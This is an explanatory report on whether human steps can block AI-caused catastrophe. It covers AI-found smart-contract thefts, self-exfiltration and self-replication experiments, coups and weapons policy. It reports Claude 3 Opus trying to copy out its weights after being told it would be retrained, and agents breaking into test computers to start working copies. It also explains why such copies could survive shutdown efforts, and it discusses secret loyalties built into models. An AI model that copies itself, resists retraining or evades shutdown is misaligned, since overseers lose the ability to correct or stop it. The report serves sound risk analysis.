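Those totals may partly reflect memory, since the models' training data could have included descriptions of the older thefts. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after March 2025. The strongest models succeeded against 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. In another test, two models examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated takings. The whole search cost $3,476 for one of the models, GPT-5.

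That leaves a profit of about $200, too little to attract many thieves. But the search needed no insider, deceived victim or signature, and today's models are much better at hacking than the ones in the study. A simulation leaves out rival thieves and defenders who might act first, so the dollar figures are poor forecasts of real income. Developers can use the same models to find mistakes before they put money into a contract. The main limit on the damage is how much money people keep in smart contracts, which is far less than they keep in banks.

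### After the money has gone

Thieves still have to turn stolen money into something they can use, and other people can stop them. The $81 million from Bangladesh Bank that got past the queries in New York sat in Philippine accounts over a weekend and a public holiday. Bangladesh Bank asked for a freeze, but staff at the receiving bank released most of the money after the request arrived, and much of it went through casinos. A Philippine court later convicted a branch manager of money laundering. If the branch had promptly refused the withdrawals, most of the money would have been saved.

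Fraudsters who steal through ordinary bank accounts often rely on *money mules*, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Mules are easy to replace. Banks have more power to stop the theft, and British banks have tightened their monitoring of incoming payments now that the receiving bank owes half of each refund. Even so, stopping a payment is much easier than getting it back, and Frontier found that the sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

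Cryptocurrency exchanges can refuse to convert stolen coins, and the issuers of some digital tokens can freeze them. Two months after the Bybit theft, the company's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that less than 4% of the money was frozen and that more than a quarter had become untraceable. Occasionally, the people who run a cryptocurrency's network have agreed to alter its records and return stolen money. Ethereum's did not do this for Bybit, but most of them did in 2016, after someone took ether worth more than $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The fund's code happened to stop the thief from withdrawing the money for several weeks, and they agreed on the change in that time.

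These later steps block some thefts and delay others, but a thief needs to convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money only when a seller won't accept cryptocurrency. Sellers who do accept it may not know it was stolen, and some of them sell computing power, which an AI system would need to keep itself running.

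## Can an AI system copy itself and keep running without human help?

An AI model can act only while a computer is running it, and people own all the computers. A developer whose model starts doing harm can therefore switch it off, unless copies are running somewhere the developer can't reach. Copying a model mainly means copying its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Self-exfiltration* is an AI system copying its own weights to computers outside its developer's control. *Autonomous replication* is an AI system making working copies of itself on other computers without human help.

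Reports of "self-replicating AI" often conflate three events. A model's weights can leave the developer's computers and sit unused on a disk. A copy can start on another computer and run for an hour before somebody deletes it. Or copies can keep running for months while people try to remove them, and only this would leave people unable to shut the system down.

To copy itself and keep running, an AI system once seemed to need people to grant access to its weights, rent a computer under a verified identity, pay the bill and look after the hardware.

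### Getting hold of the weights

A model that customers use over the internet has no access to its own weights, which stay on the developer's servers. The weights can leave only if an employee gives someone access, or if a thief or the model itself gets past the company's security. AI agents now write much of the code at the leading developers, so some of them would presumably have less security to get past than any outsider would.

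Models have occasionally tried to copy out their own weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. Researchers trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. This behaviour seems to need such a trigger, since AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests by the end of 2025. Attempts in an experiment are also weak evidence of whether a real company's security would hold.

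The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so copying the model doesn't require getting past any security. A person decided to publish the weights and could have refused, but that one decision covers every future copy and can't be reversed. Self-exfiltration therefore matters mainly for the strongest models, whose developers keep the weights secret.

### From separate skills to a working copy

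AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, was an early attempt to measure the whole set of skills an AI system needs to copy itself and keep running. It covered four areas: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting model weights out of where they are stored, setting up a copy on a new computer, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. AISI found that models did well at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating a rental company's website, but struggled to set up copies and to keep access to the computers.

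AISI concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly. It also warned that a model able to do each task separately might still fail to carry out the whole process of self-replication.

Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the steps together in May 2026. An AI agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer on a test network, install a model there and get it to answer requests. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

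| Model | Released | Whose weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | another model's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | another model's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | another model's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | another model's | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | another model's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
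| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% in under a year is too large to be luck, even with so few runs, since the 95% intervals are roughly 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%. Claude Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target computer in all 36 of its runs, so better hacking doesn't explain the rise. Opus 4 usually failed afterwards, when it had to transfer the other model and start it.

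But Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so in every run it installed a different model instead of itself. That model was the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B, which is much weaker at this task. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which is also open-weight, did copy itself. In one demonstration it spread from a computer in Canada to three more, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes. No one intervened after the first instruction.

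Some models often refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate was about 15% if refusals count as failures. Air and colleagues don't think refusals are dependable protection, because they were inconsistent and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

### Household devices

The computers in Palisade's experiment had expensive data-centre chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who both work at Anthropic, asked whether an AI system could instead spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

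According to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with up to 30 billion *parameters* (another word for weights) could already do many of the separate steps of self-replication, but made mistakes when combining them. One model of 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests, which left out some of the security that a real attempt would face.

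A Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), states that GLM-5.2 reached all eight computers on an isolated network in four runs out of five, and seven of them in the other run. The computers were cloud machines, not household devices, and GLM-5.2 was spreading an 8-billion-parameter model instead of itself. The researchers also got a 26-billion-parameter model to run on 15 television boxes costing $55 each, where it produced about one word every three or four seconds, but they set that up by hand.

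Anthropic has shown that cheap devices can run a fairly capable model and that a strong model can spread a weak one across a test network, but it hasn't shown a small model spreading itself across household devices.

In Anthropic's forecast, Zhou and Freeman wrote that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match what GLM-5.2 did in the simplified tests by the end of 2026, and that small models able to spread their own weights "may be possible soon after". Press coverage made the forecast sound firmer. The Express Tribune reported that, at the same rate, small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, no newer result seems to have confirmed or refuted the forecast.

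### What the tests made easy

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts raised several objections to Palisade's result. The most practical one is that the strongest models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data around a company's network should attract attention. One expert, Watkins, said it was "not currently feasible" for anything as powerful as Claude Mythos to replicate, because of the resources it would need.

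Watkins was talking about the strongest AI systems. For now, a model small enough to be copied unnoticed is much less capable than the ones its developer guards. The usual reply is that capable models are getting smaller. A model of 8 billion parameters can fit in a file about the size of a film, and Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre chip. This is a good reply if the worry is that some AI system will spread, but it doesn't address the strongest ones.

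Palisade's target computers were also easy to break into, since each had one simple flaw and no further defences. The agent had to find the flaw itself, but the researchers told it which computer to attack. Air and colleagues list these limits. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding computers that an AI agent can reach and break into and that also have suitable chips. The 81% is therefore best read as Claude Opus 4.6's success rate after the researchers had removed most of the difficulty.

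Two developments since May have weakened this objection. Household devices are far more numerous than servers with data-centre chips, and their security is often poor. Newer models have also broken into much better defended networks, as AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor showed.

Nobody has reported an AI system copying itself and surviving outside a test, although Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that models have sometimes got into real organisations' computers during tests. The lack of reports is only slightly reassuring, because the first model to complete Palisade's sequence in most of its runs did not come out until February 2026. Criminals may also see little reason to try, since ordinary malware is smaller and already works. A criminal who released such a system would be a perpetrator, but its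 spread would need no further human decision.

### Staying ahead of the people removing it

Starting copies is easier than keeping them running. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that AI agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments at that time, but could not have made them highly robust.

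Whether a population of copies survives depends on how fast it grows and how fast people remove it. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to double within days. If it doubles every three days when nobody interferes, it grows by about 26% a day, so people have to remove about 21% of the copies every day to keep the number level. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to figures that Air and colleagues cite. If nobody notices the copies for that long, there are ten times as many to remove.

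In Palisade's tests, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes. At that speed, the copies would run out of suitable computers long before the ten days were up, so their number would depend mostly on how many such computers exist. Servers with the right chips are still a small fraction of those on the internet.

People have usually stopped computer worms, programs that spread by themselves, by fixing the flaw they depend on. An AI system might not depend on any particular flaw, in which case fixing one would slow its spread without stopping it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a test worm of this kind, which ran open-weight models on the machines it took over and worked out a different approach for each target.

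Even an ordinary worm can be hard to eliminate. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, and several hundred thousand still carried it a decade later, although Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared. The copies survived without anyone defending them because the computers' owners didn't know about them or didn't bother to remove them.

Anthropic similarly wants people to make devices harder to break into, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

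### Checking who rents a computer

An AI system could rent computers instead of breaking into them, but cloud companies have a reason to refuse because they don't want to host criminals. They can ask for proof of identity before they open an account. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. DNA suppliers do similar checks on their customers.

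Identity checks were among the tasks that models struggled with on RepliBench in 2025. But these checks have the same weaknesses as other gatekeepers' approvals. The company checks a document, which doesn't show who or what will use the account. A stolen account has already passed the check, as has one opened by a paid helper. An order for computing power also reveals less than an order for DNA, because a customer who rents one chip to run an open-weight model looks like thousands of honest customers. If one company refuses, another may be less careful, perhaps in a country that doesn't require identity checks.

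More fundamentally, nothing in the Palisade and Anthropic experiments involved renting from anyone. A copy can run on a rented computer or on a hijacked one, and either is enough, so no identity check can be mandatory in the sense used here. Nor is payment, since the owner of a hijacked computer pays for it. (An AI system that did rent would have to earn or steal the money.)

Identity checks could still limit how powerful the copies become. The researchers at Anthropic considered a past criminal network of more than two million hijacked household devices. If AI systems had taken over the whole network, 华尔街见闻 reports, its output would have equalled that of about 40 Nvidia H100 chips, a common data-centre model. Renting 40 of those chips costs between $100 and $160 an hour at the prices that Air and colleagues give. A small company can rent that much computing power on a credit card. An AI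 system that wanted more would have to take over servers with data-centre chips, which their owners watch more closely, or get past an identity check.

For this reason, later checks may matter more than the first one. A cloud company can see how much each customer uses and can end the service at any time. If a customer that started with one chip now wants a thousand, the company has good reason to check its identity again.

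### Repair, electricity and the decision to switch off

Computers wear out, and people still replace them, repair the networks and run the power stations. Any AI system needs people to take these steps if it is to keep running for years. But the steps are poor chokepoints because people do this work for other reasons. For example, people plug in television boxes to watch television. A power station engineer supplies every computer in the region and can't cut off only those running an unwanted copy.

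An AI system's reliance on people to maintain the electricity supply limits what it could do and still keep running. If it killed or disabled enough people that the electricity failed, its computers would stop too, unless machines had taken over the maintenance. A system could still cause a catastrophe by accident, or if it wasn't trying to keep running.

Switching the computers off is the human step that matters most for safety. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, that company can do it. When copies run in rented data centres, the owners of those centres can do it if somebody tells them which customers to check. No single owner could switch off copies running on household devices. In 2021 police in several countries broke up Emotet, a large criminal network of hijacked computers, by taking over the servers that controlled it and sending out an update that removed the software.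 This method would not work if every AI copy carried its own model and needed no instructions, because there would be no controlling servers to take over.

People could still block the traffic, fix the devices or unplug them, but thousands of companies and millions of households would have to take part. Some of the computers would also be doing useful work, and a hospital can't casually disconnect a machine its staff need. An official who orders a large shutdown on uncertain evidence may cause more harm than the copies have so far. These obstacles would delay the response and help the copies survive, even if everyone involved wanted them gone.

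### How much harm copying can do

A worm can cause damage just by spreading. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer, which contained no instructions to destroy or steal anything, generated so much traffic that it shut down thousands of American cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. Slammer was only a few hundred bytes long, and at first the number of infected computers doubled in seconds. An AI system stored in a file of several gigabytes can't spread that fast. If it did nothing but copy itself, it would slow down devices, use electricity and cost companies money to remove, which falls far short of a catastrophe.

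Leading developers now treat replication as less of a danger in itself, even though models have become better at it. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues note that the company demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. This is defensible if the companies test properly for the harms that copies could cause. But it also means that fewer people have to review a model when it first becomes able to spread.

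Replication makes other pathways more dangerous because it weakens the checks on them. A developer can't ban a copy running on someone else's computer the way it can ban a customer who uses its model for an attack. Copies can also keep trying, for as long as they last, until a fallible check fails to stop one of them. To do catastrophic harm, they would still have to complete one of those other pathways, including any human steps it contains. Forty chips' worth of computing power is also a modest amount for that purpose.

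## Does taking political power still need people to vote or obey?

A ruler needs people to count the ballots, collect the taxes, guard the prisons and keep the electricity on, and a government would not last long if they stopped. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1741 that the governed always have force on their side, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Seizing political power therefore involves more human steps than any other pathway, and millions of people could refuse to do their part.

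AI could weaken people's ability to block someone from taking power by refusing to vote or obey. It could change what people want, so that they vote for or obey someone they would otherwise have refused. Or it could do their work, so that someone seeking power no longer needs them. Researchers have tested the first possibility in large experiments, but the second is still mostly a forecast.

### How far a chatbot can move an opinion

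The largest experiments took place in the United Kingdom. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, averaging nine minutes, with a model that was trying to persuade them. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

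The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to supply facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Extra training for persuasiveness raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest means could therefore build a persuasive model themselves, so an AI developer can't prevent mass persuasion by refusing to help.

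More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' factual claims were rated as accurate, but the accuracy of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on information. Models pushed to give more facts presumably run out of accurate ones. False claims don't seem to make models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

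*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* the same month, focused on candidates instead of policies. Its experiments covered the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That shift is small, but Lin and colleagues found the effects larger than those usually observed from video advertisements. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about 10 points. Americans had probably already heard more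 about their candidates, so a chatbot had less new information to give them.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that these chatbots also made false claims, particularly when they argued for right-wing positions.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the British experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. A campaign that talked to voters in the last week before polling day would lose less of its effect than that by the time they voted.

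### Better than the experts

Campaigns already hire persuasive people, so AI changes little unless it is better or cheaper than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's views compared with a neutral chat.

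| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and studied what it would have written in their place. They still lost, and their improvement from coaching could be due to chance. But when the AI had to write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage therefore came from volume. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

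In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did in the same kind of chat. This is the best evidence that a chatbot can change what people do as well as what they tell a survey. However, people are easily persuaded to give to a children's charity, and few have opposed one for years the way many voters have opposed a political party.

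### From an opinion to a vote

The 3.9-point shift measures movement on a scale of support for Harris, not the share of voters who switched. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on that scale still prefers Trump and will presumably vote for him. A shift that small can change the preference only of people who were already near the middle, and some of them won't vote. The British experiments measured agreement with policies, which is even further removed from voting, because people often vote for a party whose policies they partly dislike.

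The participants were also paid to take part, and it is unclear whether people would sit through a long, fact-filled political argument without pay. Hackenburg and colleagues say this may be the most important practical limit on AI persuasion.

Field studies support the view that mass persuasion has small effects. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on how American campaigns contact voters, such as through door-to-door visits, phone calls and post. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. AI also had little visible effect on the 2024 elections, despite fears that it would. Meta said that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's major elections.

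Neither finding settles the question for today's models. Kalla and Broockman studied mostly brief contact, with persuaders who had far fewer facts available than a chatbot does. Meta counted posts that others could see, but fact-checkers can't see what is said in a private conversation. Such conversations may already be happening, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports in their 2026 study that some campaigns and secret influence operations use AI systems to text back and forth with voters.

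Small effects can still decide a close election. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about five million. Suppose a campaign had used AI to talk with 2% of those voters (100,000 people) and had persuaded 2% of them (2,000 people) to switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would have changed by 4,000 votes. That would not have changed the result in Georgia, but it would have been enough in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes. If the campaign had reached 10% of Georgia's voters, the margin would have moved by 20,000 votes and the state would have gone the other way. The number of people willing to talk matters at least as much as how persuasive the model is.

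Rival campaigns can buy similar models, so much of their effect may cancel out. A company with a popular chatbot is more worrying because it already has an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If a company built a slight preference for one candidate into a popular chatbot, it would reach far more people than any campaign could text, and the other side would have no equivalent.

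### Why voters are a weak check

Voting is a nearly ideal way for people to refuse, because the ballot is secret in most democracies and no one can punish a voter for a choice. Voters still fail as a chokepoint because they may not know that there is anything to refuse.

Telling people that an AI will try to persuade them doesn't seem to be enough to protect them. The participants in Lin's experiments already knew this, and their views shifted anyway (Nature Asia, 2025). To resist, a person would have to pick out the false claims from the true ones. In the most persuasive conditions of the British experiments, a model made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and about 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate.

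Persuasion is not always manipulation, though. Someone who changes their mind after hearing accurate facts is doing what voters are supposed to do, and an AI that informed people well would make elections better. But a voter talking to an AI can't easily tell whether it is informing or manipulating them.

Voters who recognize that an argument is false control only their own votes, so the candidate it helps can still win if enough others believe it. Voters can usually reverse that result at the next election. It becomes a catastrophe mainly if the winner cancels that election or ignores its outcome, which requires people to enforce the decision.

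### When soldiers and officials refuse

In March 1920 a brigade of nationalist soldiers marched into Berlin, drove out the elected government and installed an official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Kapp gave up after four days in which senior civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and a strike by millions of workers left Berlin without trams, water or power.

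Refusal had also helped Kapp at the start. The government fled because army leaders wouldn't order their troops to fire on other German soldiers. Since soldiers can refuse to stop a coup, replacing them with obedient machines would help governments facing coups as well as plotters.

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of them moved slowly, and one commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it.

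Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for other people to cooperate with a coup. Even dictators currently rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If AI systems did that work, a leader could insist that they obey one person, and nobody would be left to refuse. Someone involved in building the systems could also give them a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and the armed forces might then deploy those systems. A small group with sole access to the strongest models could plan and hack better than anyone trying to stop it. Davidson et al. think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI companies, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

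AI could replace much of the labour that surveillance has required. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of roughly 16 million people. Someone had to listen to the recordings and read the letters. Language models can now read text in bulk, so a government that had people's messages would need far fewer staff to find its critics. That would also leave fewer staff who might leak information or ignore what they found.

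Replacing soldiers with software can make a coup easier even if the software sometimes refuses orders. Suppose a coup needs ten army units, and each commander obeys with probability 0.8. If the commanders decide independently, all ten obey only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If copies of one AI model control all ten units, and the model accepts this sort of order with probability 0.8, all ten obey about 80% of the time, because the copies will nearly always decide alike, without waiting to see what the others do. Real commanders are less independent than this simple calculation assumes. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so a few early refusals can set off many more.

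### How convincing is the coup argument?

The argument concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The AISI tests described earlier suggest that today's models have become much better at hacking. But nobody has shown an AI system that can hold a street, search a building or guard a prison without people, and a coup involves a good deal of such work. A coup therefore still requires human soldiers and police. How long it will require them depends more on progress in robots and drones than on progress in chatbots.

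A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* raises a different problem. People who seize power with AI have to trust it, and they can't easily use other people to control it during the takeover. This would make it much easier for an AI system with its own goals to take power instead. The risk might deter a sensible plotter, though many plotters in the past have trusted the wrong allies. If it doesn't, the danger is greater than the original argument implies.

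Other people would also have AI, so a parliament, a rival company or a loyal part of the army might use similar models to detect a plot to take power. This objection is strong unless one organisation's models are much better than the others'.

Developers could also train models to refuse to help overthrow a constitution. Such a model would be a gatekeeper in every office and vehicle that used it, and it couldn't be bribed or threatened as a colonel can. All the copies would refuse together, so the correlation in the toy calculation would work against the plotters. But whoever can retrain the model can remove the refusal, so the value of this safeguard depends on whether one person can order that change without others noticing.

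If machines also run the economy, a general strike like the one in 1920 would be much less effective, and ordinary people could lose influence even without a coup.

### Who decides on a nuclear launch

Governments' strongest promises to keep a person in control of a decision concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them, the first time the American and Chinese presidents had taken this position together. They did not sign a treaty or agree on any inspections, and an outsider could hardly verify what software a launch system contains.

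The US Congress put a similar principle into the defence authorisation act for 2025, which states as US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act sets no penalty for breaching this policy. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and others, which lapsed, would have gone further by forbidding the government to spend money on a system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

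Both commitments keep the human step, but they don't make it a good chokepoint. In the United States, the president can decide without any other official's agreement. Officers still have to carry out the order and may refuse an illegal one, but they have minutes to judge and are trained to act quickly. If the president were the perpetrator, the commitments would leave the decision in the perpetrator's hands.

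A promise about the decision also doesn't cover the information it is based on. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a satellite warning of five American missiles and reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. If AI systems interpret the warnings, the person who decides may see only their conclusion. People also tend to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough (automation bias), which makes a doubt like Petrov's less likely.

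### What the Pentagon's weapons policy requires

American policy allows autonomous weapons, although reports often wrongly say that it requires a human to approve every lethal strike. The Defense Department issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

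A commander can exercise that judgment in advance by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on. This is much like the standing authorisations that let an AI agent spend money. The commander takes responsibility for the whole operation without seeing each target. Navies have accepted this for decades in weapons such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, because a person would react too slowly. However, fighters in a city are harder to tell from civilians than approaching missiles are.

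For many new autonomous weapons, the directive requires senior officials to review the design before development and again before use. These officials can block a whole class of weapon. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent, and a secretary can rewrite the directive because it is only department policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees a critical gap in the lack of agreement on what the directive's basic term, "autonomous weapons", means.

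In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The new version was due in September but doesn't seem to have been published by early December. Under the memorandum, it should "respect the chain of command", defined as the succession of people who direct action towards a lawful objective. That wording guards against a machine acting without orders, but does much less to guard against an unlawful order from the top. The main protection against such an order would still be subordinates who refuse to carry it out.

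The military is preparing to use many more of these weapons. The Pentagon has set near-term deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the autumn, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Congress might write a human role into law. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A provision approved by a committee has no legal force unless it survives into the final act. A statute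 would be harder to change than a directive because the defence secretary couldn't rewrite it alone.

### What happened when a supplier refused

In early 2026 Anthropic refused the US government's terms for military use of Claude. The company had loosened its rules for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, gives the sequence of events. In January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain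 risk, and his staff then ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The government replied that it could not accept any restrictions. The difference between "lawful" and "acceptable" matters most for surveillance. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law may still allow extensive surveillance.

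Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, the company challenged both designations, and the courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She also blocked Trump's ban on Anthropic across the government, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson,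 thought the law was written with hostile states in mind and aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

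Whoever wins in court, the refusal has had a limited effect on what the military can do. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief said that about 90% of its classified AI work had already moved away from Anthropic and that he expected the rest to follow that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic met two of the conditions for a chokepoint, since it understood the request and was able to refuse, but not the last, because the customer could go elsewhere. At most, the refusal delayed the uses it objected to by some months. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business, a loss other suppliers will have noticed.

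The June memorandum makes a similar refusal less likely to work in future. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, and they must bring in models from several vendors. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, though agency heads can grant temporary exceptions.

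There is a serious argument for these rules. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president, and a company able to switch off an army's software would hold a dangerous kind of power. Davidson and his co-authors name the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup. Buying from several suppliers also makes it harder for any one of them to build a secret loyalty into the whole system. The rules therefore protect against a coup by a supplier, but they also remove a possible obstacle to a coup by the government.

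If companies can't refuse, the decision passes to people inside the government, such as the lawyer who reviews an operation and the officer who receives the order. Many people still hold these jobs in December 2026. A law on lethal force like Kelly's would help keep people in them, but no such law protects most of officials' office work, and an agency can give that work to software simply to save money.

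## Can AI systems hire people or use robots for steps they cannot do?

Most physical tasks don't require a particular person. Anyone with a car can deliver a parcel, so if one person refuses, someone else can do it. For such tasks, an AI system that can't do the work itself needs only one person who is willing, or one who doesn't know what the work is for. An order that needs a particular official's signature is different, because nobody else can supply it.

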